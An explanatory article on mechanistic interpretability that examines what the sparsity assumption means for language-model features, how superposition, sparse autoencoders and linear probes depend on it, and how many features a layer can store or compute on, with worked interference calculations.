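# Does the sparsity assumption hold in large language models?

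## What does the sparsity assumption say?

For large language models, the sparsity assumption is that the model internally represents a very large number of properties of the text, called features, but only a few of them are active at any one point in the text. Much work in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internals, relies on this assumption.

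A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of d numbers for the token, called an activation, where d is the width of the layer. Single numbers in the list seldom have a clear meaning, so researchers look for meaning in directions in the d-dimensional space. One direction might represent a feature such as French text, and another a feature such as a question. The activation is then a sum of the directions whose features are present, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

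This picture is the linear representation hypothesis. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits it into two claims. Linear representation is the claim that activations are such sums. Linear accessibility is the claim that a linear probe, a fixed weighted sum of the activation's entries, returns the value of each feature to within a small error. The second claim is more demanding because a probe for "cat" also picks up a share of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with the probe. This unwanted share is called interference.

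A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if a layer represents more than d features, some of their directions must overlap. Representing more features than dimensions along nearly perpendicular directions is called superposition. High-dimensional spaces contain a great many such directions, so each overlap can be small. Sparsity matters because the small errors from these overlaps add up when many features are active together.

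### Five features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard demonstration, which trains a small network on artificial data. Each example has five feature values, which are zero most of the time and otherwise random numbers between 0 and 1. The network multiplies these values by a matrix to compress them into two numbers. It then reconstructs the five values by multiplying the two numbers by the matrix's transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped), adding a constant to each result and applying a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on features that the experimenters designated as important. Each of the matrix's five columns is the direction that represents one feature in the two-dimensional plane.

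What the network learns depends on the feature frequency p, the share of examples on which a feature is active. When every feature is always active, the network gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At p = 0.2, it keeps four features in two pairs, and the two features in each pair point in opposite directions. At p = 0.1, it keeps all five, arranged in a pentagon.

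*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why rarity matters with an even smaller example, in which two independent yes-or-no features, each active with probability p, share a single dimension. The activation is the first feature minus the second. One ReLU reads a positive number as the first feature, and another reads a negative number as the second. This fails only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². They then cancel to zero and both readings are wrong, so the expected error is 2p². Keeping one feature and ignoring the other gives an expected error of p, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.1, the expected error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without. This advantage depends on the ReLU. The best purely linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features become, and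 in the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, a network without the ReLU never kept more features than it had dimensions.

The frequency of a single feature also affects how the network represents it. Elhage and colleagues started from a pentagon of five features at p = 0.05 and changed the frequency of one. When they made it more common, the other four moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer, and past a threshold the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs, leaving the rare feature without a direction. So a feature can be too rare to be represented even when it is as important as the others. In *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, a small experiment posted on a web forum, Jain (2024) varied the frequencies of all five features and found that the network usually represented three and never more than four. Jain does not report whether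 the uneven data had the same average number of active features as the even data, so the unevenness itself may not be the cause.

This demonstration has two limits that matter for language models. First, the experimenters built the sparsity into the data. They based this choice on the observation that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King and most positions in an image do not contain a dog's head. The experiment therefore shows what a small network does if features are sparse, but not whether a language model's features are sparse. Second, the number of features is fixed at five, so the average number active on one example is 5p, which falls from 5 to 1 to 0.5 across the three settings. Making each feature rarer therefore also reduces the average number active at once, but in a real model, rare features need not mean few active features.

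### How a sparse autoencoder works

Nobody has a list of the features in a real model, so researchers estimate them, most often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations from a dictionary of directions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied one to a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model. The SAE's first half multiplies the activation by a matrix and applies a ReLU, which gives one non-negative number for each dictionary entry, called a latent. The second half multiplies each number by its latent's direction and adds up the results. Training on 8 billion activations penalised the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations, and also the sum of the latents' values. The second penalty pushes most latents to zero on any given token.

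The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents. When a dictionary has more latents than the layer has dimensions, infinitely many combinations of latents can reconstruct the same activation, and only the requirement that few of them be nonzero can single one out. The method therefore depends on the sparsity assumption. A latent may or may not match a feature that the language model uses, and Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

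### Four claims under one name

Writers on this subject use "sparsity" for at least four different claims:

- Few features are active on each token. The active count k is far below the width d.
- Most features are rare. The frequency p is small for most of them.
- Features far outnumber dimensions. The number of features m that the layer can represent is far above d.
- Few latent tasks are active on each input. A latent task is a piece of knowledge or skill that helps to predict some tokens and is irrelevant to the rest. The claim is that the number of active tasks z is far below the total T that the network can do.

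A simple identity connects the first three. Averaged over tokens, the active count is the sum of all the feature frequencies:

k = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ

This holds even when features tend to occur together, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. A model with a million features, each active on one token in 10,000, has k = 100, and so does a very different model with a hundred features that are always active. The table compares them with three other cases, for a layer of width 4,096.

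| Features at the layer | Average k | Few active per token? | Mostly rare? | Far more features than dimensions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000, each active on 1 token in 10,000 | 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 100, always active | 100 | Yes | No | No |
| 1,000,000, each active on 1 token in 100 | 10,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2,000, each active on 1 token in 1,000 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 100 always active, plus 1,000,000 each active on 1 token in 100,000 | 110 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

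A common argument for sparsity leaves out the third case. Garg and colleagues motivate their assumption with the intuition that any piece of text expresses only a small fraction of all possible concepts. That is surely right, but it only means that the active count is small relative to the number of features, whereas interference depends on the active count relative to the width. With a million features, a small fraction such as one per cent is 10,000 active features, more than twice the number of dimensions. The range of most interest in their mathematics, where the active count grows only as the logarithm of the number of features, is narrower than the intuition supports.

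In the last case, 100 of the 110 active features are always on. The million rare features account for the other ten, so we learn almost nothing about them by measuring k.

If few features are active and features far outnumber dimensions, then most features must be rare. With k = 100 and a million features, at most 10,000 features (one per cent) can be active on more than one per cent of tokens, because otherwise the features' frequencies would add up to more than 100. The converse is false, as the third case shows.

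An average also hides variation between tokens. A mean of 100 could come from 50 active features on 99 tokens out of 100 and 5,050 on the remaining one. The mathematical guarantees of Garg and colleagues apply to inputs with at most k active features, so at k = 100 they would not cover that last token. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a study of the same kind of toy model, defines sparsity by the mean number of active features. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, a forum post, defines it as the extent to which features tend not to be active at the same time, and uses detectors for dogs, cats and giraffes as its example. Features that always occur in groups would not be sparse by this definition, even if each were very rare.

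Counting features is also difficult because the world contains more features than a model represents, as Lawrence Chan points out in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (2024). If the environment contains 10 million features, a model of width 10,000 might represent a million of them, or only ten. The model would be in superposition only in the first case. The richness of language is therefore a reason to expect many features, but it cannot by itself show that a given layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

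There is no single correct way to divide the world into features. Chan imagines a library whose books come in three genres and four languages. If "language" and "genre" are the features, there are two, and both apply to every book. If the features are yes-or-no questions such as "is it in French?", there are seven, and two are active on any book. If each combination of genre and language is a feature, there are twelve, and one is active. All three descriptions contain the same information, but the average frequency of a feature falls from 1 to 2/7 to 1/12. The first two are compositional codes, which describe many things by combining a few shared attributes instead of giving each thing its own direction. A claim about how sparse a model's features are therefore depends on what one counts as a feature. Chan says he has no good definition of a feature and knows of none in the literature. Elhage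 and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively chose properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

The claim about latent tasks differs from the other three because it concerns what the network does with its features. Closing a bracket in a line of Python is a latent task, as is recalling which club a footballer plays for. A task's circuit is the part of the network's computation that carries it out. Even an accurate count of active features does not determine the number of active tasks. A single feature for French text can feed thousands of circuits, while closing one bracket may draw on several features. Some active features may feed no circuit at all. Shi and colleagues note that a probe can succeed on a property that the network's computation never uses.

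### Low dimensionality, quiet neurons and sparse weights

Three other properties are often called sparsity or something similar. The first is low dimensionality, which means that the activations for all tokens together lie close to a space with far fewer than d dimensions. The hundred always-active features have this property, since their sums can fill at most 100 dimensions. A million rare features with directions spread throughout the space do not have it, even though each activation is a sum of about a hundred directions. The usual method for finding a low-dimensional space is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most.

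Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks move between the two arrangements. They gave a network two dimensions to represent six features, which came in three correlated pairs. When the features were very rare, the network arranged all six in a hexagon with the partners side by side. As the features became more frequent, each pair merged into a single direction for its average, and when they were very frequent, the result matched PCA.

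The second property is sparse neuron firing, in which most neurons in a layer output zero on a given token. Each neuron is one coordinate axis of the space, but a feature can point in any direction, so one active feature can slightly change the output of every neuron. Many neurons can therefore be active even when few features are. Forcing most neurons to output zero does not isolate features either. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which removed superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

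They explain the result with a toy case in which one neuron either fires or does not, and four equally common features never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that token perfectly and otherwise guesses among the other three, for an average loss of about 0.8. If the neuron is ambiguous and fires for two of the four features, the model always guesses between two tokens, which lowers the average loss to about 0.7.

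In mixture-of-experts models, the network itself is sparse, because each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports that neurons in these models more often represent a single feature than neurons in ordinary models do. It attributes the difference to the network's sparsity rather than to feature sparsity alone.

The third property is sparse weights, meaning that most of the connections in the network are zero. These connections stay zero whatever the input, whereas the set of active features changes from token to token. The pentagon example shows that the two kinds of sparsity are independent, because its data are sparse but hardly any of the ten weights that encode it are zero. Changing the weights can still affect how features share neurons. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Kong and colleagues, who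 split neurons into more sparsely connected ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. On Boolean logic tasks, accuracy rose and the neurons became less mixed. Random splits did nearly as well, so the gain did not depend much on sorting the features correctly.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Researchers were first drawn to superposition because most neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Chan cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an earlier model. Short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, because a layer with more features than neurons must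 use some neurons for several features. But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, and Chan describes three other ways they can arise.

In the simplest case, there are no more features than neurons and the feature directions are perpendicular, but they do not line up with the neurons. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features on two neurons. Rotating the feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular, and rotating back recovers both features completely. Training may stop at such a solution. Sometimes mixed neurons are even the sensible solution. For example, a network of four neurons can multiply two numbers x and y by using x + y and x − y, so a single neuron fires when either number is large.

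Another possibility is that the network represents some features non-linearly. When researchers rescaled the activation at one layer of an image classifier without changing its direction, the label changed from cougar to fire screen. The remaining possibility is a dense code, similar to the binary addresses in a computer's memory, in which no direction has a meaning of its own. Chan thinks the known codes of this kind are too contrived for training to find, but does not rule out something similar where a network must memorise large amounts of patternless data.

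None of this is strong evidence against superposition. Chan does not demonstrate that these alternatives explain polysemantic neurons in real models and expects superposition to account for a substantial fraction of them. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured the relative contributions. They also review a study in which Gurnee and colleagues examined neurons in the early layers of Pythia, a family of open language models. Single neurons responded both to a particular compound word and to unrelated word sequences, and for one compound, the sum of three neurons' activations identified it almost perfectly. Superposition would produce this pattern, but so could a combination of finer features, and the study did not attempt to show that features outnumber neurons.

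### Which methods rely on which claim

A linear probe for a property that the researcher chooses in advance relies on none of the four claims. It only needs that property to be linearly accessible, so it would also work in the model with a hundred always-active features. The success of probes is therefore good evidence for the linear representation hypothesis but no evidence for sparsity. PCA relies on low dimensionality, as does most research on "disentangled" representations. Chan observes that this research almost always assumes fewer underlying variables than the model has dimensions, whereas superposition requires more.

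SAEs rely on few features being active at once. The usual choice of a dictionary much wider than the layer also assumes that features outnumber dimensions. In addition, SAEs rely on each feature being a single direction at a single layer. Shi and colleagues point to representations of the days of the week that form a circle in two dimensions, which may not fit this last assumption. An SAE still returns a reconstruction when an assumption fails, so its output alone does not reveal the failure.

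Theories of how much a layer can store limit how many features can be active on one input, and the total number of features matters much less. The rarity of individual features matters instead in toy models of training, where it determines which features receive a direction at all.

Theories of computation in superposition, in which circuits share neurons as features share dimensions, assume that few tasks are active at once. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks are noisily simulating much larger and sparser ones, which is a claim about computation as much as storage. Parameter decomposition, a newer family of methods, relies on a related assumption. These methods try to split the trained weights into components so that each input uses only a few. If many circuits ran on every input, no such split would exist, even in a layer where few features were active.

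## How many features can a layer hold, and how many can be active at once?

A layer can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, but far fewer of the corresponding features can be active at once. Elementary probability largely answers both questions, at least for directions chosen at random. As an example, we can use a layer of width 4,096 that represents a million features.

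### How much random directions overlap

One can build a random direction by setting each of its d entries to +1/√d or −1/√d by coin toss. The squares of the entries add up to 1, so the direction has length 1. The overlap between two such directions is their inner product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Each of the d products is +1/d or −1/d with equal probability, so the overlap averages zero. Each product has variance 1/d², and variances of independent terms add, so the variance of the overlap is d × 1/d² = 1/d. The typical size of an overlap is the square root of this variance, 1/√d. At a width of 4,096 this is 1/64, or about 0.016, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. An overlap of 1/64 corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees.

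Much larger overlaps are very rare. Garg and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, to show that the size of an overlap exceeds μ with probability at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). At this width, the probability of an overlap above 0.1 is less than three in a billion.

Now compare one direction with m others. The expected number of overlaps above μ is m times the probability for one pair, and the largest overlap lies roughly where this expected number falls to one. Leaving out the factor of 2, which hardly matters, we solve m × exp(−dμ²/2) = 1 and get

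μ ≈ √(2 ln m / d)

For a million features, the result is 0.082, which is the largest overlap between one particular direction and any of the others. Because there are about m²/2 pairs, the largest overlap anywhere in the set is higher, at √(4 ln m / d), or about 0.12. Both formulas overestimate by a few per cent at these sizes.

Only the logarithm of m appears in the formula, so extra width easily makes up for extra features. With 100,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, a given direction's largest overlap with any other is about 0.17. With ten trillion directions (roughly one for every token in a typical training run) in 8,192 dimensions, it is about 0.09. The larger set has a hundred million times as many directions but about half the overlap, because log m grows by a factor of 2.6 while the width grows by a factor of nearly 11.

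Placing the directions carefully instead of at random would not reduce the required width by much. Random directions need a width of the order of ln m / μ² to keep every overlap below μ. A theorem by Alon, which Garg and colleagues rely on, implies that any placement needs at least the order of ln m / (μ² ln(1/μ)). The two widths differ only by the factor ln(1/μ), which grows slowly as μ shrinks.

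Even small overlaps between features add up. Shi and colleagues review a lower bound on the total. For any m directions of length 1 in a layer of width d, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs, are at least m(m − d)/d. With a million features at width 4,096, the squared overlaps of an average feature with all the others sum to at least 243. If every feature were active with strength 1 and a random sign, the interference in an average reading would be about 16, against a true signal of 1. It is easy to pack a million directions into the layer, but they are useful only if most of the features are inactive most of the time.

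### What happens when several features are active

Suppose that k features are active, each with strength 1, and that the probe for each feature is simply the feature's own direction. The probe for an inactive feature should return 0, but it returns the sum of k overlaps. Each overlap has variance 1/d, so the sum has variance k/d and a typical size of √(k/d). Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, start from the same estimate. Repeating the earlier step for m inactive features gives the largest false reading among them:

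√(2k ln m / d)

The table applies this to the example layer. A feature that is present should have a reading of 1. The last column assumes that false readings follow a normal distribution.

| Active features (k) | Typical false reading | Largest of a million false readings | Absent features that read above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | None |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.37 | None |
| 37 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Usually none |
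| 100 | 0.16 | 0.82 | About 700 |
| 300 | 0.27 | 1.42 | About 32,000 |

With 20 active features, a threshold of 0.5 separates present features from absent ones. With 100, the absent features that cross the threshold outnumber the present ones by seven to one, even though the largest false reading is still below 1. With 300, some absent features have higher readings than most of the present ones.

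Comparing the largest false reading with 1 is too lenient, because true readings vary too, as the probe for an active feature picks up overlaps with the other k − 1 active features. Li and colleagues derive the exact joint distribution of the readings for directions with normally distributed entries. The false readings scatter around 0 and the true readings around a value near 1, with almost the same spread. The lowest true reading is therefore about 1 − √(2k ln k / d), and a threshold can separate the two groups only if the lowest true reading exceeds the largest false one. In the example, this is possible with up to roughly 60 active features.

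A formal guarantee gives a somewhat lower number. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers an arbitrary fixed set of k active features and random directions. Without other noise, every reading is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

d ≥ 2k ln(2m/δ) / ε²

With an error tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of one per cent, the example layer can have 26 features active at once. Vompa also ran simulations, with 40,000 trials for each setting, on layers of 64 to 512 dimensions with up to 4,096 features and 24 active ones. The normal approximation closely predicted the failure rate when failures were rare. These layers are much smaller than those of a language model, and the simulations drew the active features at random, so they test the algebra but not whether it applies to text.

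The size of false readings depends far more on how many features are active than on how many the layer holds. If the largest false reading must stay below 0.5, a layer of width d that holds m features can have at most about k = d/(8 ln m) active at once. This gives 37 active features for a total of a million, 25 for a billion and 18 for a trillion. Going from a million features to a trillion therefore halves the number that can be active, and doubling the width restores it.

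Three further details affect how to apply these figures to a real layer:

- **Strength.** The variance of the interference is the sum of the squared strengths of the active features, divided by d. A hundred features with strength 0.1 cause no more interference than one feature with strength 1, so a plain count of active features can exaggerate the problem. The weak features are themselves hard to read, however. With 20 features active at full strength, a feature with strength 0.3 lies below the largest false reading.
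- **Features that are always active.** A layer could reserve a hundred dimensions for a hundred permanent features and keep all other directions perpendicular to them. If ten of a million rare features were also active, the largest false reading among the rare features would be only 0.26. A layer with a hundred active features that are all rare has a largest false reading of 0.82. The two layers have almost the same k, so the average active count alone does not determine the interference.
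- **The number of probes.** No layer reads a million features separately. Garg and colleagues point out that a next layer with d₂ neurons has only d₂ linear probes. If 16,384 neurons each looked for one feature while 100 were active, about 11 of them would wrongly read above 0.5. That may be tolerable, although a neuron that combines several features is in a different position, and the limits on computing with features in superposition are tighter than the limits on storing them.

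### Recovering features by any method

Better methods than a linear probe can, to some extent, handle hundreds of active features, but every method needs a limit on how many are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. It represents red, green and blue by three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The three directions add up to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three colours to a mixture leaves its position in the plane unchanged. A dark red, with only one third of the full amount of red, therefore lands on the same point as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, and no decoder can tell them apart. If at most two of the three colours can be present, each point corresponds to exactly one mixture.

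Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that reconstructs sparse data from a small number of measurements, generalises this. Garg and colleagues state its classical result, which is that a width of order k ln(m/k) is enough to recover every set of k active features and their strengths exactly, if the directions are suitable. The standard recovery method, basis pursuit, finds the list of feature strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among all lists that would produce the observed activation.

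The factor k ln(m/k) is roughly the amount of information needed to specify which features are active. Picking out 100 features from a million takes about 1,470 bits, and picking out 300 takes about 3,900. A layer of 4,096 dimensions could hold either list if each dimension carried one reliable bit. This is only a rough guide to the required width because, as Shi and colleagues note, a dimension's capacity depends on its precision, and a dimension with unlimited precision could carry any amount of information.

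However, basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for every activation, whereas a neuron in the next layer applies a simple function to a fixed weighted sum. If the model is to use its features in one step, the limit for linear readout applies.

### Recovering features with a linear readout

Garg and colleagues prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the width needed in this case. They require a single set of m probes to return every feature to within ε, for every combination of at most k active features with strengths between −1 and 1. A width of order k² ln m is enough for a fixed ε, and a width of order (k²/ln k) × ln(m/k) is necessary. The required width therefore grows almost as fast as k², whereas for basis pursuit it grows in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor.

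A width proportional to k² ln m is enough because the directions can then be chosen so that all their overlaps are smaller than ε/k. Any probe picks up at most k of these overlaps, and their sum is below ε even if they all have the same sign. Random directions meet this condition at a width of about 4k² ln m / ε², by the formula for the largest overlap in the whole set. In the example layer, with a tolerance of 0.5, the guarantee covers only four active features. Covering 20 would take a width of about 88,000.

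The proof that nearly this much width is necessary has to rule out better designs, including those in which a feature's probe differs from its direction. The overlaps between probes and feature directions form an m × m table. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each probe has to respond to its own feature. Because the vectors have only d dimensions, Alon's theorem limits how small the other entries can be. If d is too small, every large group of features contains a pair that overlaps by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then implies that there are enough such pairs for some probe to overlap by that much with 2k features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so an input that activates exactly those k features produces an error greater than ε.

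This bound also holds for a probe followed by a bias and a ReLU, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. If an absent feature reads higher than a present one before the ReLU, it cannot read lower afterwards.

In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, a network kept more features than dimensions only if it had a ReLU. This is compatible with the result of Garg and colleagues because the two count errors differently. The toy networks are penalized for every false reading, however small, and a ReLU with a negative bias removes the small ones. Garg and colleagues ignore errors below ε, so removing them gains nothing.

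This analysis requires each probe to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features, but it doesn't require the feature directions to be nearly perpendicular to each other. Garg and colleagues show this by adding one large component to every feature direction and a different large component, shared by all the probes, to every probe. All the feature directions then point almost the same way, as do all the probes, but the readout still works. This is impossible if both sets of vectors have length close to 1, in which case the feature directions must be nearly perpendicular, as is usually assumed. Strong overlaps between feature directions therefore don't by themselves show that the features interfere.

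### Worst case and typical case

For the same layer, Garg and colleagues' guarantee covers four active features, whereas the earlier calculation allowed 37. Both figures are correct, because the guarantee holds for every combination of active features, including the worst one, while the earlier calculation applies to a combination unrelated to how the directions overlap.

The worst combination for an absent feature consists of the features whose directions have the largest positive overlaps with its own. In the example layer, the 20 largest overlaps average about 0.07, so activating those 20 features together produces a false reading of about 1.4. Twenty features picked at random typically produce a false reading of 0.07, because most of their overlaps are smaller and the positive ones largely cancel the negative ones. Interference grows in proportion to k in the worst combination, but only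 with the square root of k in a random one. This difference accounts for the extra factor of k in the required width.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove results of both kinds for a readout like that of the toy models, with a bias and a ReLU. When each feature is active independently with the same probability, the readout identifies exactly the active features with high probability, as long as the expected number active is at most of order d/ln m. This assumes that the directions overlap little and spread almost evenly through the space. When the readout must work for every combination of active features, the limit falls to order √(d/ln m) for random directions and order √d for equiangular tight frames, which are arrangements where every pair of directions overlaps by the same, smallest possible amount.

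The typical case is probably more relevant to a language model than the worst case. Training reduces the average loss over a large body of text, so errors on combinations of features that almost never occur add little to the loss. The model doesn't need to handle every set of 20 features out of a million, since nearly all of those sets would make no sense as descriptions of a passage.

Real combinations are not random either. Features of text occur in groups, and a trained model may give related features similar directions. Vompa uses the example of "Christmas" and "December". If these two features have overlapping directions, each strengthens the reading of the other, which helps when they occur together, as they usually do. But to represent "Christmas in July", the model has to read "Christmas" without "December". If many related features were active together and their directions all overlapped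 positively, the false readings of other features in the group would add up as in the worst case. Training can also give overlapping directions to features that seldom occur together, where the overlap does little harm. The random calculation could therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic for a real model, and we cannot tell which from the mathematics alone.

A model might also get around the limits of linear readout by decoding its features over several steps. A common procedure is to estimate which features are active, compare the activation this estimate implies with the actual one, and correct the estimate. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement procedures of this kind. In principle, a model could therefore use features that neither a linear probe nor a standard SAE, which reads its latents in a single step, can read cleanly. But the proof does not show that transformers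 learn to do this in training.

### How many features are worth storing

Even if a layer has room for a million features, storing them all may not reduce its error. Whether it does depends on how the network is penalized for small errors. Suppose that exactly one feature is active on each input, with strength 1, and that all features are equally common. Leaving a feature out causes a squared error of 1 whenever it is active. Storing it along a random direction in a layer of width d removes that error but adds interference. If the layer already holds n features, activating the new one causes a false reading of about 1/√d in each of the others. That is a squared error of 1/d for each, or n/d in total. The new feature also gives a false reading whenever one of the n others is active, which adds another n/d. Adding the feature therefore reduces the total error only if 2n/d is less than 1. At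 a width of 4,096, this limits the layer to about 2,000 features, fewer than its number of dimensions.

Better directions raise this limit only a little. With a linear readout along the same directions, the lower bound on total squared overlap implies that the limit can be no higher than d. Numerical experiments with toy models have put it nearer d log d, which requires some nonlinearity in the readout. At this width, d log d is in the tens of thousands.

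If errors below some tolerance do not matter, the number of features worth storing is instead exponential in d. Random directions keep every overlap under 0.2 until there are about exp(0.2² × d/4) of them, which is roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ at this width. The two results differ because squared error adds up many tiny errors. With a million features stored and one active, hardly any false reading exceeds 0.1, but the squares of the false readings add up to about 244. Storing nothing would be better by that measure, since the error would be only 1.

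Squared error does not limit a layer to few features if the readout can remove small errors first. With one feature active at a time, we could subtract 0.12 from every reading, apply a ReLU and scale the surviving reading back up to 1. The error would then be essentially zero with all million features stored. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also combine a small negative bias with a ReLU, and note that a slight rescaling brings the true readings close to 1. This method stops working as more features become active. With 100 active, we would have to subtract about 0.82, which would remove roughly an eighth of the true readings along with the false ones.

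A tolerance for error seems to describe a language model better than squared error does. A later neuron that detects one feature is affected only by the interference in its own reading, not by the sum of the errors over a million other features. A neuron that adds up many features would accumulate their errors, so the tolerance cannot be the same everywhere. Still, a toy network that stores only a modest number of features under squared error gives little reason to expect the same of a language model. We also can't safely infer from the exponential figure that a model stores an exponential number of features, because a language model's loss is neither a tolerance nor squared error.

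### From available room to actual use

All these calculations assume a value of k. They show that if only a few dozen features of similar strength are active at a time, a layer of ordinary width has room for millions or even trillions of features, each readable by a linear probe. This removes a potentially decisive objection to superposition, that thousands of dimensions could not hold so many features. Garg and colleagues go further and describe their upper bound as theoretical evidence for the superposition hypothesis.

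A layer's capacity is hardly evidence that a trained model uses superposition, because capacity depends on the layer's width, and training doesn't change the width. A layer of the same width that represented only a hundred features, all of them always active, would have the same capacity. Garg and colleagues add that superposition appears necessary given how many concepts a model needs to generate text. This is a better argument, but it depends on the richness of language rather than on the geometry, and it fails if the model uses a compositional code.

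If a linear probe is to read each feature reliably, a layer of width 4,096 cannot hold a million features along unrelated directions with 300 of them active at full strength on a typical token. Reducing the total to 10,000 features hardly helps, because the largest false reading is still about 1.2. If the active count turned out to be in the hundreds, at least one of the other assumptions would have to be wrong. The model might represent few enough features to keep them almost perpendicular, most of the active features might be weak, or the model might read its features in a more complicated way or tolerate many errors. The storage argument therefore depends on how many features are active at once, and we cannot work out that number by counting dimensions.

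## How sparse must tasks be for a network to compute them in shared neurons?

A network can share neurons between tasks only if very few tasks are active on the same input. A layer of 16,384 neurons has room for 1,024 tasks if each task gets its own 16 neurons. A construction that shares neurons can guarantee about 10,500 tasks if at most 10 are active at once, but only about 105 if at most 100 are active. These figures ignore constant and logarithmic factors, which make the real limits tighter.

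A network computes in superposition when it performs more non-linear operations than it has neurons, on features that themselves share dimensions. This is harder than storing features in superposition because inactive circuits still add noise, while inactive features add nothing to the activation. A circuit's weights stay in the network whatever the input, so they multiply any interference that reaches them and pass the result to the next layer. A network with T circuits therefore has about T sources of noise on every input, although only z of the circuits carry a signal.

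### Half a million AND gates in one layer

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts with a simple task. Given m yes-or-no features, at most k of which are active, the network has to compute the AND of every pair. One neuron can compute the AND of one pair by adding the two features, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so this method takes 499,500 neurons.

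The shared version connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1, and again subtracts 1. A neuron outputs zero unless at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of a pair, one averages the outputs of all neurons whose subsets contain both features.

Suppose that the layer has 16,384 neurons and that each feature connects to any given neuron with probability 1/32. An average pair then has 16 neurons in common. With five features active, there are three cases:

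- If both features of the pair are active, each of the 16 neurons outputs at least 1, and the reading is about 1.1.
- If only one is active, the reading should be 0. But a neuron outputs 1 or more whenever its subset also contains one of the other four active features, so the average reading is about 0.12.
- If neither is active, a neuron fires only when its subset contains two of the five active features, and the average reading is about 0.01.

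The layer thus gives a usable reading for nearly all of the half a million gates, about 30 per neuron. Only the second case breaks down as more features become active. With 33 active, the average false reading is 1, which is as large as the signal.

In the proof, the connection probability is log²m/√d, and the layer's width only has to grow as a power of log m. This assumes that each input feature has its own input dimension. If the inputs are in superposition too, the width has to grow as a power of m, which is about √m in the paper's theorem but m^(2/3) in its abstract.

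A deep network must also stop errors from growing between layers. Hänni and colleagues insert an error-correction layer after each layer of gates. This layer moves slightly wrong feature values closer to 0 or 1, which is possible because the correct values are always 0 or 1. A network of width about m^(2/3)k² can then run a logical circuit with m gates per layer to almost any depth. It gives the right answer on all but a negligible fraction of inputs with at most k active features.

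Because of the factor k², the circuit a network can run shrinks quickly as more features become active. Solving the formula for circuit width shows that a network of width d can run a circuit of width d^1.5/k³. For d = 16,384 and a single active feature, that is about two million gates per layer. For five active features it is about 17,000, roughly one per neuron, and for ten it is about 2,100. So in this construction, superposition stops being useful at this width once more than five features are active, even before counting logarithmic factors.

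### The limit set by the number of weights

No construction can do much better than one gate per weight. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove this by counting in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They consider networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of pairwise ANDs. Each list is a different function and needs different weights, so the weights must contain enough bits to distinguish the lists. A list of m′ gates requires at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, so it can compute at most on the order of n²/log n gates.

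Choosing a gate's two inputs from a million features takes about 39 bits. A 16,384 × 16,384 matrix has 268 million weights, so at one usable bit per weight it could specify at most about seven million gates. The bound does not depend on the activation function or the arrangement of the network, and Adler and Shavit extend it to networks that make some errors.

The single layer of Hänni and colleagues can exceed this limit when m is very large, but only because it computes every possible pair, which is one fixed function and so takes no information to specify. Later weights have to specify which gates matter, and they do not count towards the layer's width.

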